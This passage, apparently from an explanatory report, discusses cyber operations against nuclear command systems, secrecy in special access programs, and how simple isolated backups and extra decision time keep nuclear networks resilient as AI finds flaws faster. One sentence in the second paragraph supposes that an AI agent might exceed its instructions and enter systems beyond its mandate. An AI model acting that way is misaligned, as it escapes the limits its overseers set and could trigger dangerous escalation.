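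Secrecy makes this hard. Lindsay points out that cyber options tailored to foreign nuclear command, and nuclear war plans generally, are kept in special access programs, which only a few approved people may know about. An officer who understands the malware may not be allowed to discuss it with one who understands the nuclear risk. Giving more people access would help them coordinate but would increase the chance of a leak, after which the target could remove the malware.

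A government could give a few officials access to both programs and the power to delay an operation. Their approval would take time, and the government would miss some opportunities. If the rival discovered an intrusion that the president had approved, Washington could not plausibly blame an overeager unit. An AI agent might exceed its instructions, so it would also need technical limits on which systems it can enter.

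Lindsay thinks it may be reasonable for governments to have these operations as an option in case deterrence fails, but he wants leaders to make a "mindful decision" about whether the benefit is worth the added risk that deterrence will fail.

### When flaws appear faster than repairs

If AI finds flaws faster than engineers can repair them, the most reliable measures are those that still work when the main network has an undiscovered flaw. Suppose AI raises an intruder's chance of disabling the main network from 20 to 60 percent. The chance of disabling a simple backup with very little software might stay at 5 percent. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both would then rise only from 1 to 3 percent. If the backup ran similar software and its risk also rose to 60 percent, the chance of losing both would be 36 percent even with independent failures. A small backup is also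 better suited to AI-assisted proofs than a large network.

Extra decision time remains useful as AI improves, because a leader who can wait does not have to trust what a screen shows immediately. Restraint in a government's own hacking of rivals' systems also remains useful, since better AI will help rivals find more of the intrusions that do take place. Physical separation should last longer than separation that depends on software settings. Reviews go out of date quickly, and zero trust relies on software that may have flaws of its own.

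Building the backup first matters because it lets officers disconnect a suspect network during an alarm and wait for engineers to examine it. Without a backup, disconnecting the network would cause the loss of contact that leaders fear.
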